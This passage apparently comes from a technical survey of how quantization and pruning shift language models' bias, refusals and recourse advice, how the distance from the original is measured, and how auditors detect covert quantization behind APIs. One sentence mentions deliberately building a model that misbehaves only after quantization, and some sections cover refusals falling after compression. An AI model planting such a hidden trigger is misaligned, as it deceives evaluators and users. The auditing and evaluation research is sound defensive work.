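Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that quantization barely changes a model's preferences between groups. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, they tested seven quantization settings on four models. In one test, the model makes 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions about people who differ in gender or race. Quantization changed the largest gap between groups in the probability of "yes" by less than 2 percentage points.

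However, when the models had to write an answer, either naming the person who should benefit or saying "prefer not to answer", stronger quantization made them decline less often and favor some groups more. On BBQ, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 at 4 bits and 13.0 at 3 bits with AWQ, but Qwen2.5-14B's score stayed at 2.2 at 3 bits.

Both findings can be right, because a small change in probability can change which answer the model writes. Suppose a model is asked which of two applicants, a man and a woman, should get a loan. It gives "prefer not to answer" a probability of 0.36, the man 0.34 and the woman 0.30, so it declines to choose. If compression moves 0.02 from the first option to the second, the model picks the man. His lead over the woman has grown only from 0.04 to 0.06, but if the same thing happens on many similar questions, the written answers will heavily favor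 men.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that compressed models gave lower probabilities to both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. They argue that the models had become less certain rather than less biased. This is a reasonable caution against treating a smaller gap as an improvement, but a general loss of probability doesn't explain the smaller gap by itself. If both sentences lose the same amount in log-probability, the model still gives the same one the higher probability, so compression must affect the two sentences differently to shrink the gap.

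Some of the evidence from written answers is weak. The test with the "prefer not to answer" option has only 140 prompts. In another test, which has 200 prompts, the model predicts people's incomes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between men and women rose from 6.1 to 13.8 points with 8-bit GPTQ but fell to 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ, so stronger quantization did not steadily increase unfairness in this test.

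The scoring method can reverse the apparent effect of compression. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested whether a small model could tell correct answers from made-up ones. After 4-bit quantization, the same model's accuracy on the same questions rose by 9.8 points when they compared the probabilities of the full answers and fell by 13.6 points when the model had to choose a letter.

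Short tests can also miss bias that appears in longer answers. Ferrara's magazine article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) reports that compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but about one in four of their answers to open questions, in eight languages, contained a stereotype. This is good evidence that short tests miss a problem. It is weak evidence that compression caused the problem, because the rate stayed between 24% and 27% at every level of compression examined, which the underlying study, *QuantiBias* (2026), describes as roughly flat.

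### Pruned language and speech models

The rise in bias cited earlier from *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* came from one of three models that the researchers pruned with Wanda. They asked each model 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, and counted stereotyped answers:

| Model | Sparsity | Change in perplexity | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
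| Mistral-7B | 50% | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | +62.8% | 28.2% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | +657% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70% | +337% | 14.9% | 38.1% |

At 50% sparsity, perplexity was a misleading guide to bias. It hardly changed for the one model that became much more biased, and it rose substantially for the two that didn't. At 70%, the pruned Gemma model had probably lost the ability to answer the bias questions. It chose the stereotyped answer and "can't be determined" about a third of the time each, as a model guessing among three options would.

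The researchers also report that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at 70% sparsity, and they compare this with the 21% of responses that flipped in Hua and colleagues' study. The two figures measure different things. In the first, a question counts as newly biased if the original model never gave a stereotyped answer in five attempts and the pruned model gave at least one. A model that guessed at random each time would give at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts on 87% of questions.

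*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) applies a similar analysis to quantization. Stereotyped answers increased most on questions about socioeconomic status, by an average of 9.8 points. The paper attributes the small overall changes to the many questions whose answers never change, so it examines the affected questions separately. Separating them helps find new stereotyped answers, but questions that start with no stereotyped answers can only get worse, so a fair count must also include the questions on which stereotyped answers disappeared.

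The speech recognizer in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* gives a clearer example of a group losing while the average improves. The researchers connected Whisper, a speech model, to a language model and removed Whisper's top layers two at a time. At each step they retrained the small network that connects the two models. They measured word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words spoken:

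| Speakers | All layers | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |

With two layers removed, most of the overall improvement came from Native American speakers, while the error rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so random variation in retraining could explain a change this small.

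With eight layers removed, the average error rate was clearly worse too. The gap in error rate between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio between their rates had fallen slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, so whether the disparity widened depends on the measure. The gap in points seems more useful here, because a user who has to correct the transcript will notice the extra wrong words.

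Training the language model further reduced errors for every group, but it helped the best-served speakers more. With ten layers removed, the extra training lowered the error rate by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers. The other tests did not show the same hidden loss. Smaller versions of Whisper got worse on average as soon as they lost two layers. On a different set of English and Dutch recordings, overall errors rose from the first step, and differences between accents persisted but did not grow in relative terms.

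### Refusals

Refusals are especially sensitive to small changes, because a different word near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized versions, using another language model to judge whether each reply did what the user had asked.

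At 8 bits, the judgment of whether a reply was harmful changed on 3.0%, 9.6% and 10.1% of one set of harmful requests, depending on the model. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which was not significant. At 4 bits, the overall rate changed for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 45.0% of a second set of 400 requests before quantization and 34.8% afterwards. It stopped complying with 54 requests and started complying with 13.

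The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, so its lower rate of harmful replies was not simply a gain in safety. On the first set of requests, 4-bit quantization had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B, raising its rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%.

Ege Kaya then tested whether any change to the weights as large as the rounding errors would have these effects. Random changes of that size moved the rates in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular errors a quantization method makes. Consistent with this, another popular 4-bit format shifted neither model's rates. An evaluator can't infer a model's refusal rate from the number of bits, or from tests of a different 4-bit version.

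Abbas and colleagues found larger changes in some even smaller models. They gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, before and after 4-bit quantization. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 percentage points, and 28.1% of its responses flipped between refusal and non-refusal. Gemma-3-1B's refusal rate fell by 6.2 points and 17.7% of its responses flipped, so it refused about 12% of the instructions only before quantization and about 6% only after. Four of the eight models refused significantly less often, and none refused significantly more often.

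These figures depend on how the researchers recognize a refusal. Their first method searched the start of each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and it found only a third of the refusals that human readers identified. It missed some because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that the search didn't recognize, and others because the refusal began too late in the reply. A corrected search found 80% of the refusals that readers identified, and by that measure refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points after quantization. Using the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that harmful help rose by 2.6 points, a smaller change than the fall in refusals, as a reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless to the person asking.

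### Advice that stops working

Compression can also invalidate what a person was told about how to change a model's decision. For example, when a model rejects a loan application, the lender may tell the applicant that paying off a debt would lead to approval. Researchers call this recourse and usually look for the smallest realistic change that would reverse the rejection, which places the applicant just inside the decision boundary.

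Suppose a model approves applicants with a score above zero, and each $1,000 of savings adds 0.10. An applicant with a score of −0.30 learns that saving another $3,100 will be enough, since that raises the score to 0.01. If quantization lowers the applicant's score by 0.05, the same savings raise it only to −0.04, and the model rejects the application again. The applicant now needs to save slightly more than $3,500. The model's accuracy may not change, because few people in the test data have scores so close to zero.

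Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, measured how often this happens with models that predict income, credit risk and reoffending from tables of personal data. They computed advice with the original model and checked it against quantized versions, whose accuracy was at most 0.3 points lower. The table gives the share of recommended changes that stopped working:

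| Quantization method | Income | Credit risk | Reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits throughout (LSQ) | 16.3% | 14.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 bits throughout (PACT) | 14.9% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Different precision for each layer | 12.1% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Trained to preserve advice | 6.1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

With the first three methods, the smallest change that would work also grew by 15% to 23% on average. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which penalizes the quantized model during training for rejecting people who have followed advice based on the original model. It had roughly half as many failures as the best ordinary method, and the smallest change that would work grew by 6% to 8%.

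Yahyati and colleagues also prove that Kiselev's condition for correct answers applies to advice. The advice keeps working if its margin is more than twice the largest shift in any score. A lender could use this result by recommending a slightly larger change than the minimum, though the applicant would then have to do more. For new applicants, it is simpler to compute the advice with the quantized model. That doesn't help people who received advice before the lender compressed the model, so the lender would have to check the old recommendations and honor those that no longer work.

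### Testing the version that people use

Developers often evaluate a model at full precision and then release a compressed copy, or other people compress it after the release. The results above show why the original's bias and refusal scores don't carry over to the compressed copy. The original scores don't even reliably predict how compressed models will rank against each other. In Hua and colleagues' conversation test, 4-bit quantization moved Qwen2.5-3B from fifth to first in the ranking from least to most biased, and Llama-3.2-1B from second to fourth.

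A developer can also deliberately make a model that misbehaves only after quantization. Testing it at full precision would not reveal this.

Ferrara argues that regulations that rely on model evaluations, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, should require developers to state which version they tested. The label "4-bit" is too vague, since two 4-bit versions of the same model can refuse different requests. Developers should identify the exact file, the quantization method and the software that runs the model. Ferrara also recommends testing open-ended answers in several languages, which is sensible even if compression isn't the main cause of the stereotypes in those answers.

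Repeating the tests need not take long. Hua and colleagues estimate that running all 13 of their datasets on one model takes about 17 hours on one graphics processor. A developer who releases five compressed versions could therefore test them all in less than four days on one processor.

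## Measuring the distance between the original and the compressed model

Different measures of how far a compressed model's behavior has moved from the original's require different data. The flip rate requires questions with known answers. The rate of decision changes requires only the two models' choices, while KL divergence and total variation require the probabilities behind those choices. Customers who use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a company's servers, may receive only the text of its replies, without those probabilities.

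### Four measures on one question

Suppose a question has three options. The original model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the compressed model gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. The answer changes from A to B, which is a decision change. It is also a flip if the right answer is A or B. If the right answer is C, both models are wrong and the score stays the same.

Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the original gives to option *v*, and *q*(*v*) the probability that the compressed model gives to it. Total variation is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

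TV = ½ × Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)| = ½ × (0.08 + 0.08 + 0) = 0.08

This is the amount of probability that has moved, here from A to B. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)) ≈ 0.087 − 0.073 + 0 = 0.014

Each term is the drop in an option's log-probability after compression, multiplied by the probability that the original model gave that option. The sum is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the compressed model gives zero probability to an option that the original might have chosen.

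For a test with *N* questions or a text with *N* tokens, the evaluator averages TV and KL over all *N* items. The rate of decision changes is the fraction of items on which *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are highest for different options.

| Measure | What it needs | Value in the example | Correct answers needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | Scored answers | 1 if A or B is right, 0 if C is right | Yes |
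| Decision changes | Each model's choice | 1 | No |
| Total variation | Probabilities | 0.08 | No |
| KL divergence | Probabilities | 0.014 | No |

An operator can calculate the last three on live traffic by running a random sample of users' requests through both models. For a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, Nikolić and colleagues report that saving all the original's probabilities for later comparison takes about 485 KB per token of text, while saving only the 60 most likely tokens takes 480 bytes. Felicio kept the top 64 tokens and treated the rest as a single token, which typically lowered KL by only 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%.

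### Why perplexity misses much of the change

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, averaged over a text. Suppose the original model gives two such tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.25 and 0.4. The product is 0.1 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 3.16, although one probability has halved and the other has doubled.

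Dutta and colleagues found this kind of balance in four quantized versions of a Llama 2 model. When they plotted the change in each token's log-probability, the gains and losses were roughly symmetric around zero. They argue that symmetric noise of any size would leave perplexity unchanged, as it did in their demonstration with artificial noise.

That demonstration overstates the case, because probabilities have to add up to one. Adding random noise to every log-probability usually pushes the total above one. Bringing it back to one means subtracting the same amount from every token's log-probability, including that of the token that actually comes next. On average, this subtraction raises log-perplexity by as much as the KL divergence. Dutta and colleagues report a KL of 5.67 for their strongest noise, which would raise perplexity from 5.70 to about 1,650. Perplexity could stay at 5.70 only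 if they calculated it before the subtraction.

The argument works better for mild compression. If compression adds random errors of about 0.2 to the logits, many token probabilities change by about 20%, but perplexity rises by at most 2% because the gains and losses mostly cancel. The remaining increase grows only with the square of the error size. Perplexity therefore rises under symmetric noise, but too little to show how many individual predictions have changed.

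### Comparing the models on the same text

Researchers compare two language models token by token by giving both the same text and recording the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. They call this teacher forcing, because each model predicts from the given text even where it would have chosen another token. The text can be an ordinary document or an answer the original model wrote.

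Suppose the original model wrote "The total is 12, so each child gets 3", and the compressed model would have written "15" instead of "12". Teacher forcing records one decision change, then has the compressed model continue from the original's "12". If the compressed model were writing freely, it would continue from "15" and probably give each child the wrong number. A harmless change, such as "sum" for "total", also counts as one decision change.

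Two compressed models can be the same measured distance from the original and still differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that both gave a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of decision changes. Accuracy fell by 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose by 4.8 points with Wanda.

Tests with free generation show more of the damage, especially on tasks with long answers. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit Llama flipped 14.3% of its answers on GSM8K but only 2.1% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Length is probably not the only reason, since the original model also scored much higher on TriviaQA (82%, compared with 55% on GSM8K).

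The choice of text also affects results under teacher forcing. When Felicio had chat models continue raw Wikipedia text, nearly all the Gemma outputs fell into repetitive loops. The next token in a loop is easy to predict, so the same KL came with about a tenth as many decision changes. Felicio discarded those texts, and evaluators who generate reference answers automatically should also check for loops.

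### Which measure tracks changed decisions

Felicio used teacher forcing to compare the measures on 802 altered copies of 19 language models. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, removed layers and random noise, and the texts came from five collections. (Felicio calls decision changes "flips", though nobody scores the answers.)

Total variation was close to the share of token choices that changed. The median ratio of that share to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore usually means that about 4% of token choices have changed.

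KL doesn't directly measure the share of decisions that changed. That share was roughly the square root of KL times a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of decisions had changed.

The three-option example shows where the square root comes from. If compression moves half as much probability, the compressed model gives the options 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10. Total variation halves to 0.04, but KL falls to a quarter, from 0.0142 to 0.0036. KL is at its minimum when the models agree, and a smooth curve near its minimum rises with the square of the distance from it. The number of decision changes grows in proportion to the shift, so it grows with the square root of KL.

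An improvement in KL therefore looks larger than the corresponding reduction in decision changes. Felicio compared Gemma models that Google had trained for 4-bit use with ordinary Gemma models rounded to 4 bits afterwards. The training reduced KL to 29–57% of its usual value, but reduced decision changes only to 55–77% of their usual level.

The multiplying factor varies mainly because KL is averaged over all tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose two texts both have an average KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In the second, one token in ten has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, so the average is only 0.032. If the chance of a change at each token is proportional to the square root of its KL, the second text has about a third as many changes. Solutions to math problems resemble the second text, because the model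 gives most tokens a probability near 1 and compression disturbs only a few. In ordinary prose, the KL is spread more evenly across tokens.

To see how often this would mislead a reader, Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose rates of decision change differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gave the smaller distance to the model with more changes:

| Comparison | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
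| --- | --- | --- |
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL therefore reliably ranks compressed versions of one model on one text, but KL figures from different reports are hard to compare. Felicio points out that an evaluator who can run both models should count the decision changes instead, which takes no more work.

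### Why total variation comes so close

Total variation need not match the share of changed decisions. If compression lowered a model's confidence in every token it chose from 0.99 to 0.95, total variation would be 0.04 and no decision would change. Felicio proves only that a decision can't change unless total variation at that token is at least half the original model's margin in probability. In the three-option example, the margin is 0.10, so a change requires a total variation of at least 0.05.

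The match comes from averaging over tokens with many different margins. Suppose only two tokens compete, and the original gives its first choice a probability of *P*. If the margin in log-probability shifts by a small amount Δ*g*, *P* changes by *P*(1 − *P*) × Δ*g*, and the size of that change is the total variation. As the margin grows from zero, *P* rises from ½ to 1, and adding up *P*(1 − *P*) over all those margins gives exactly ½. If margins are spread evenly with density ρ, average total variation is

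ρ × (average size of Δ*g*) / 2

Felicio derived the same expression for the share of decisions that change. In real models, large margins are less common than small ones, which lowers total variation, but tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises it by about the same amount.

The match depends on how models spread their probabilities, so it could fail on new kinds of text. Felicio tested this with solutions to Python programming tasks, using eight models from the earlier study, and wrote down five predictions before generating the solutions. The ratio of decision changes to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, and the square-root pattern held in every model.

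The other three predictions concerned how KL converts into decision changes, and each failed for at least half the models. One predicted that every type of compression would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve, and it failed for all eight models. That test was strict, since only 38% of the earlier cases would have passed it. But the typical deviation from the KL curve was also three times as large as before, at 7.5%, and the largest was 43%. Measured against total variation, the typical deviation was 2.7%. Pruning half the weights spread its effects more evenly across the code than other methods did, so it changed more decisions than expected from its KL.

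Total variation did less well on models new to the study. For Mistral-Nemo, the typical ratio on code fell to 0.91, so total variation slightly overstated the number of changes. When Felicio used one text to predict decision changes on another, the typical error for the three new models was 10% to 16% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL.

Dutta and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips, which is compatible with these failures. Theirs is a rank correlation, which measures only whether KL and flips put the models in the same order, and taking a square root never changes an order. They also calculated it on a single test, MMLU, so differences between texts did not affect it. And their compressed models ranged from almost no flips to 13.6%, a spread so wide that most pairs are easy to put in order. KL can rank models almost perfectly under those conditions, even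 if the same KL corresponds to very different numbers of changes elsewhere.

### Distance without direction

A distance measure can show that many answers have changed without showing whether the model has improved. Nikolić and colleagues found no reliable link between KL and test scores among the mildly compressed versions of two models, but KL still tracked the number of flips, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other. Perplexity, decision changes and 11 other variants were not reliably linked to test scores either.

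KL was also a poor guide to which of two compressed versions would solve a given problem. Nikolić and colleagues looked at programming problems that exactly one of the two versions had solved. The version with the lower KL from the original had solved the problem only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance.

The weak correlation they found among "mildly compressed" versions follows partly from their definition, because they drew the line where the correlation between KL and scores stopped being significant. They repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations were again weak (−0.07 and −0.23). But selecting models with nearly equal scores leaves little variation for KL to explain. When they included versions that had lost up to 2.5%, the correlations strengthened to −0.55 and −0.47. Even so, an engineer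 can use KL to discard badly damaged versions, but should choose among the rest by testing them on the intended task.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Khan and T tested whether disagreement between two versions of Qwen3-0.6B on a single question could warn users that an answer was wrong. Disagreement between the 8-bit model and a lower-precision copy was only about as good a warning as the 8-bit model's own uncertainty.

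When Khan and T combined disagreement with ordinary confidence, the score for detecting errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose by only 0.009 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015). For a model almost three times as large, it rose by 0.003, which could be chance. We would expect small gains given the link between margins and decision changes. Copies disagree mostly where the model was already unsure, so disagreement gives largely the same information as its confidence.

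The signal also depended little on quantization itself. Random noise in the weights, matched in size to 4-bit rounding errors, was about as informative as the rounding. Heavier compression made the signal worse, and with a 3-bit copy it reversed, scoring 0.410. That copy was close to guessing, so it disagreed most often with confident answers, which were usually right.

Running the second, 6-bit copy requires reading about three-quarters as much weight data as running the 8-bit model again. However, running the 8-bit model again with the options in a different order detected errors much better. The experiments covered only two very small models, simulated rounding and multiple-choice questions, so the results might differ for larger models or written answers.

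### When only the text is visible

An API customer usually can't see a model's weights or probabilities, and a provider might serve a quantized version without saying so. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this that uses only the text of the replies. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the original model, collects several replies from each, and checks whether replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source.

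The test compares replies position by position and counts matching tokens. Suppose two replies from the original match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the API also match at 12, and a reply from the original matches one from the API at 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both sources were the same model, it would be about zero. The auditor judges whether 4 is too large to be chance by comparing it with the distances between repeated samples from the original alone.

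With 25 prompts and about ten replies per prompt from each source, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a provider's own.) The rates for quantized versions varied enormously:

| Original model | 8-bit version detected | 4-bit version detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
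| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 93% |
| OLMo 7B | 36% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 89% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 6% | 12% |

The test flagged Gemma's 8-bit version no more often than it wrongly flagged the original, which it did in 4% to 7% of trials. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a provider is serving the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) similarly reports that the same test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%.

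Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one a Llama model served by one company, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 whose text differed from that of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. A flag doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, further training or different sampling settings. One company, Together.ai, had disclosed that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

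*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API reply per prompt. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the original model, then ranks all the replies, including the API's, by how well the original predicts their tokens. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the models differ if the API's replies land near one end too often. This test was better than Gao and colleagues' at detecting a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, one of the hardest cases in the table. It also works with ordinary prompts, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize an audit and switch to the original model.

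Some APIs return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, which carry more information than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the log-probabilities from a single output token on one fixed prompt. Quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so even one token's log-probabilities can reveal it. But they also vary slightly between runs of an unchanged model, so the auditor has to allow for that.

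Prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied can reveal a change to the model from its text output alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for these prompts by sending each of many random prompts three times, with randomness set as low as possible, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that a prompt that used to produce both answers starts to produce only one. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and it worked on most of the endpoints the researchers tried.

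The method only detects changes to an endpoint since the first measurement, so it would miss a quantized model that the provider had served from the start. And because it uses prompts chosen for being fragile, it can't estimate how many ordinary answers have changed.

Several later tests look for a different problem, a provider that replaces the advertised model with a cheaper one:

- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. They detected all 155 substitutions in their main test with no false alarms in 16 checks, then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in use.
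- Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers and text, and estimate what share of requests goes to another model.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for replies that remain unusual for the advertised model under any normal sampling settings. When another model answered 10% of requests, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints.

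These results don't apply to quantization. Gao and colleagues found that a different model is much easier to detect than a quantized version of the same one, and a test that allows for normal differences between providers may also miss mild quantization.

*AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can also reject an honest provider because of the hidden instructions that many providers add to each request. It instead compares how models choose software tools, which depends less on these instructions.

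Correctly detecting a difference between two models gives little information about quality. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between the endpoints' texts explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Customers who rely on particular answers can learn more by sending their own questions several times each to both the API and a trusted copy of the original, then counting the questions for which the most common answer differs.

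## Telling compression damage from ordinary variation

Some answers change even without compression. A language model can answer differently on another graphics processor (GPU), and two image classifiers trained on the same data can disagree about thousands of photographs. An evaluator who finds 115 flips in 1,000 questions, made up of 60 new errors and 55 corrections, therefore needs to know how many flips would have happened without compression and whether the difference between errors and corrections could be chance.

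### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Evaluators often run language models at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. This should produce the same text every time, but computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 can only store numbers about 0.0078 apart. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

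A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together (the batch size). The sums differ only slightly as a result, but this can change which token the model chooses when the top two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run chose "know" with probability 49.75%, and another chose "have" with 46.65%, just ahead of "know" at 46.64%.

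In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation mainly to batch size, which changes with the load on the server. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests. The variation doesn't come from GPUs adding numbers in a random order. The post describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical results.

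Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. That is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems, but it is enough to hide a typical loss from 4-bit quantization. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points, although more than 90% of the solutions differed between set-ups at some point. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of the solutions differed. The two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points on AIME'24.

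Kübler and colleagues measured flips in the same kind of control. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions from six tests, then changed only the computing set-up. The table compares these controls with quantized versions. It also gives separate results for MATH, in which the model writes out solutions to competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

| Change to the original run | Flip rate, all six tests | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
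| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (same command again) | 1.3% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Different type of GPU | 2.7% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 8-bit weights | 4.5% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 7.5% | 15.1% | 5.5% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 18.9% | 10.3% |

A fourth control, which used different serving software, flipped 2.8% of answers. Repeating the same command flipped 331 answers, 328 of them on MATH, so the right baseline depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro, 4-bit weights flipped about seven times as many answers as the noisiest control shown here. On MATH, repeating the run flipped more than half as many answers as 8-bit weights did.

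Subtracting the control's flip rate from the compressed model's would underestimate the effect of compression. By Felicio's formula, the share of decisions that change is proportional to the typical shift in the margin, and when shifts are independent, the squares of their typical sizes add. If noise alone changes 3% of decisions and compression with noise changes 5%, compression alone would change about 4%, since 3² + 4² = 5². The formula assumes small shifts and one close decision per answer, so for long written solutions it is safer to report both rates without a correction.

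Differences in the prompt or the scoring can also look like noise. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the date, so runs on different days give the model different text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the date difference alone could raise the share of prompts with different outputs on different GPUs by up to 37.6 points. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Five such changes to the test settings caused 0.84 to 1.59 times as many flips in the unquantized model as its quantized versions had on average. That experiment covered one small model and at most 400 questions per test, but it shows why the original and compressed models need identical prompts and scoring.

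### Retraining churn

Training adds much more variation than rounding in a finished model does. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the share of inputs on which two versions of a model disagree.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image network repeatedly on the same data. On ImageNet, every network was about 76% accurate, but two networks disagreed on 15.2% of images on average. That is more than the 12.2% of labels that changed when Zhang pruned and finetuned a different ImageNet classifier. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement was 5.7%.

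Most of this churn comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights, but rounding also contributes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a smaller network several times with the same starting weights and the same images in the same order. The networks were identical when trained on a CPU. When trained on a GPU, they disagreed on 3.7% of images, because small rounding differences grow as each training step builds on the last. They disagreed on about 8% when nothing was held fixed.

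Retraining can also show which predictions are fragile. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on eight chemistry datasets, one extra training run was better than the model's own uncertainty at identifying the predictions most likely to change. Khan and T found almost no such advantage from a quantized copy. One likely reason is that a quantized copy inherits the original's weights and most of its mistakes, while a retrained model makes some different ones.

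### Choosing a control

A control should vary everything that the compressed model varied except the compression itself:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable control |
| --- | --- |
| Does quantization change more answers than a new machine would? | The original model with another batch size or GPU |
| Did pruning change the answers, or the finetuning after it? | An unpruned copy with the same finetuning |
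| Does a network pruned during training differ more than any new network would? | A second unpruned network, trained from another random seed |
| Is one quantization method better than another? | Several versions from each method, with different calibration samples |
| Does early exit change the answers? | The same network with all its layers running, on the same serving software |

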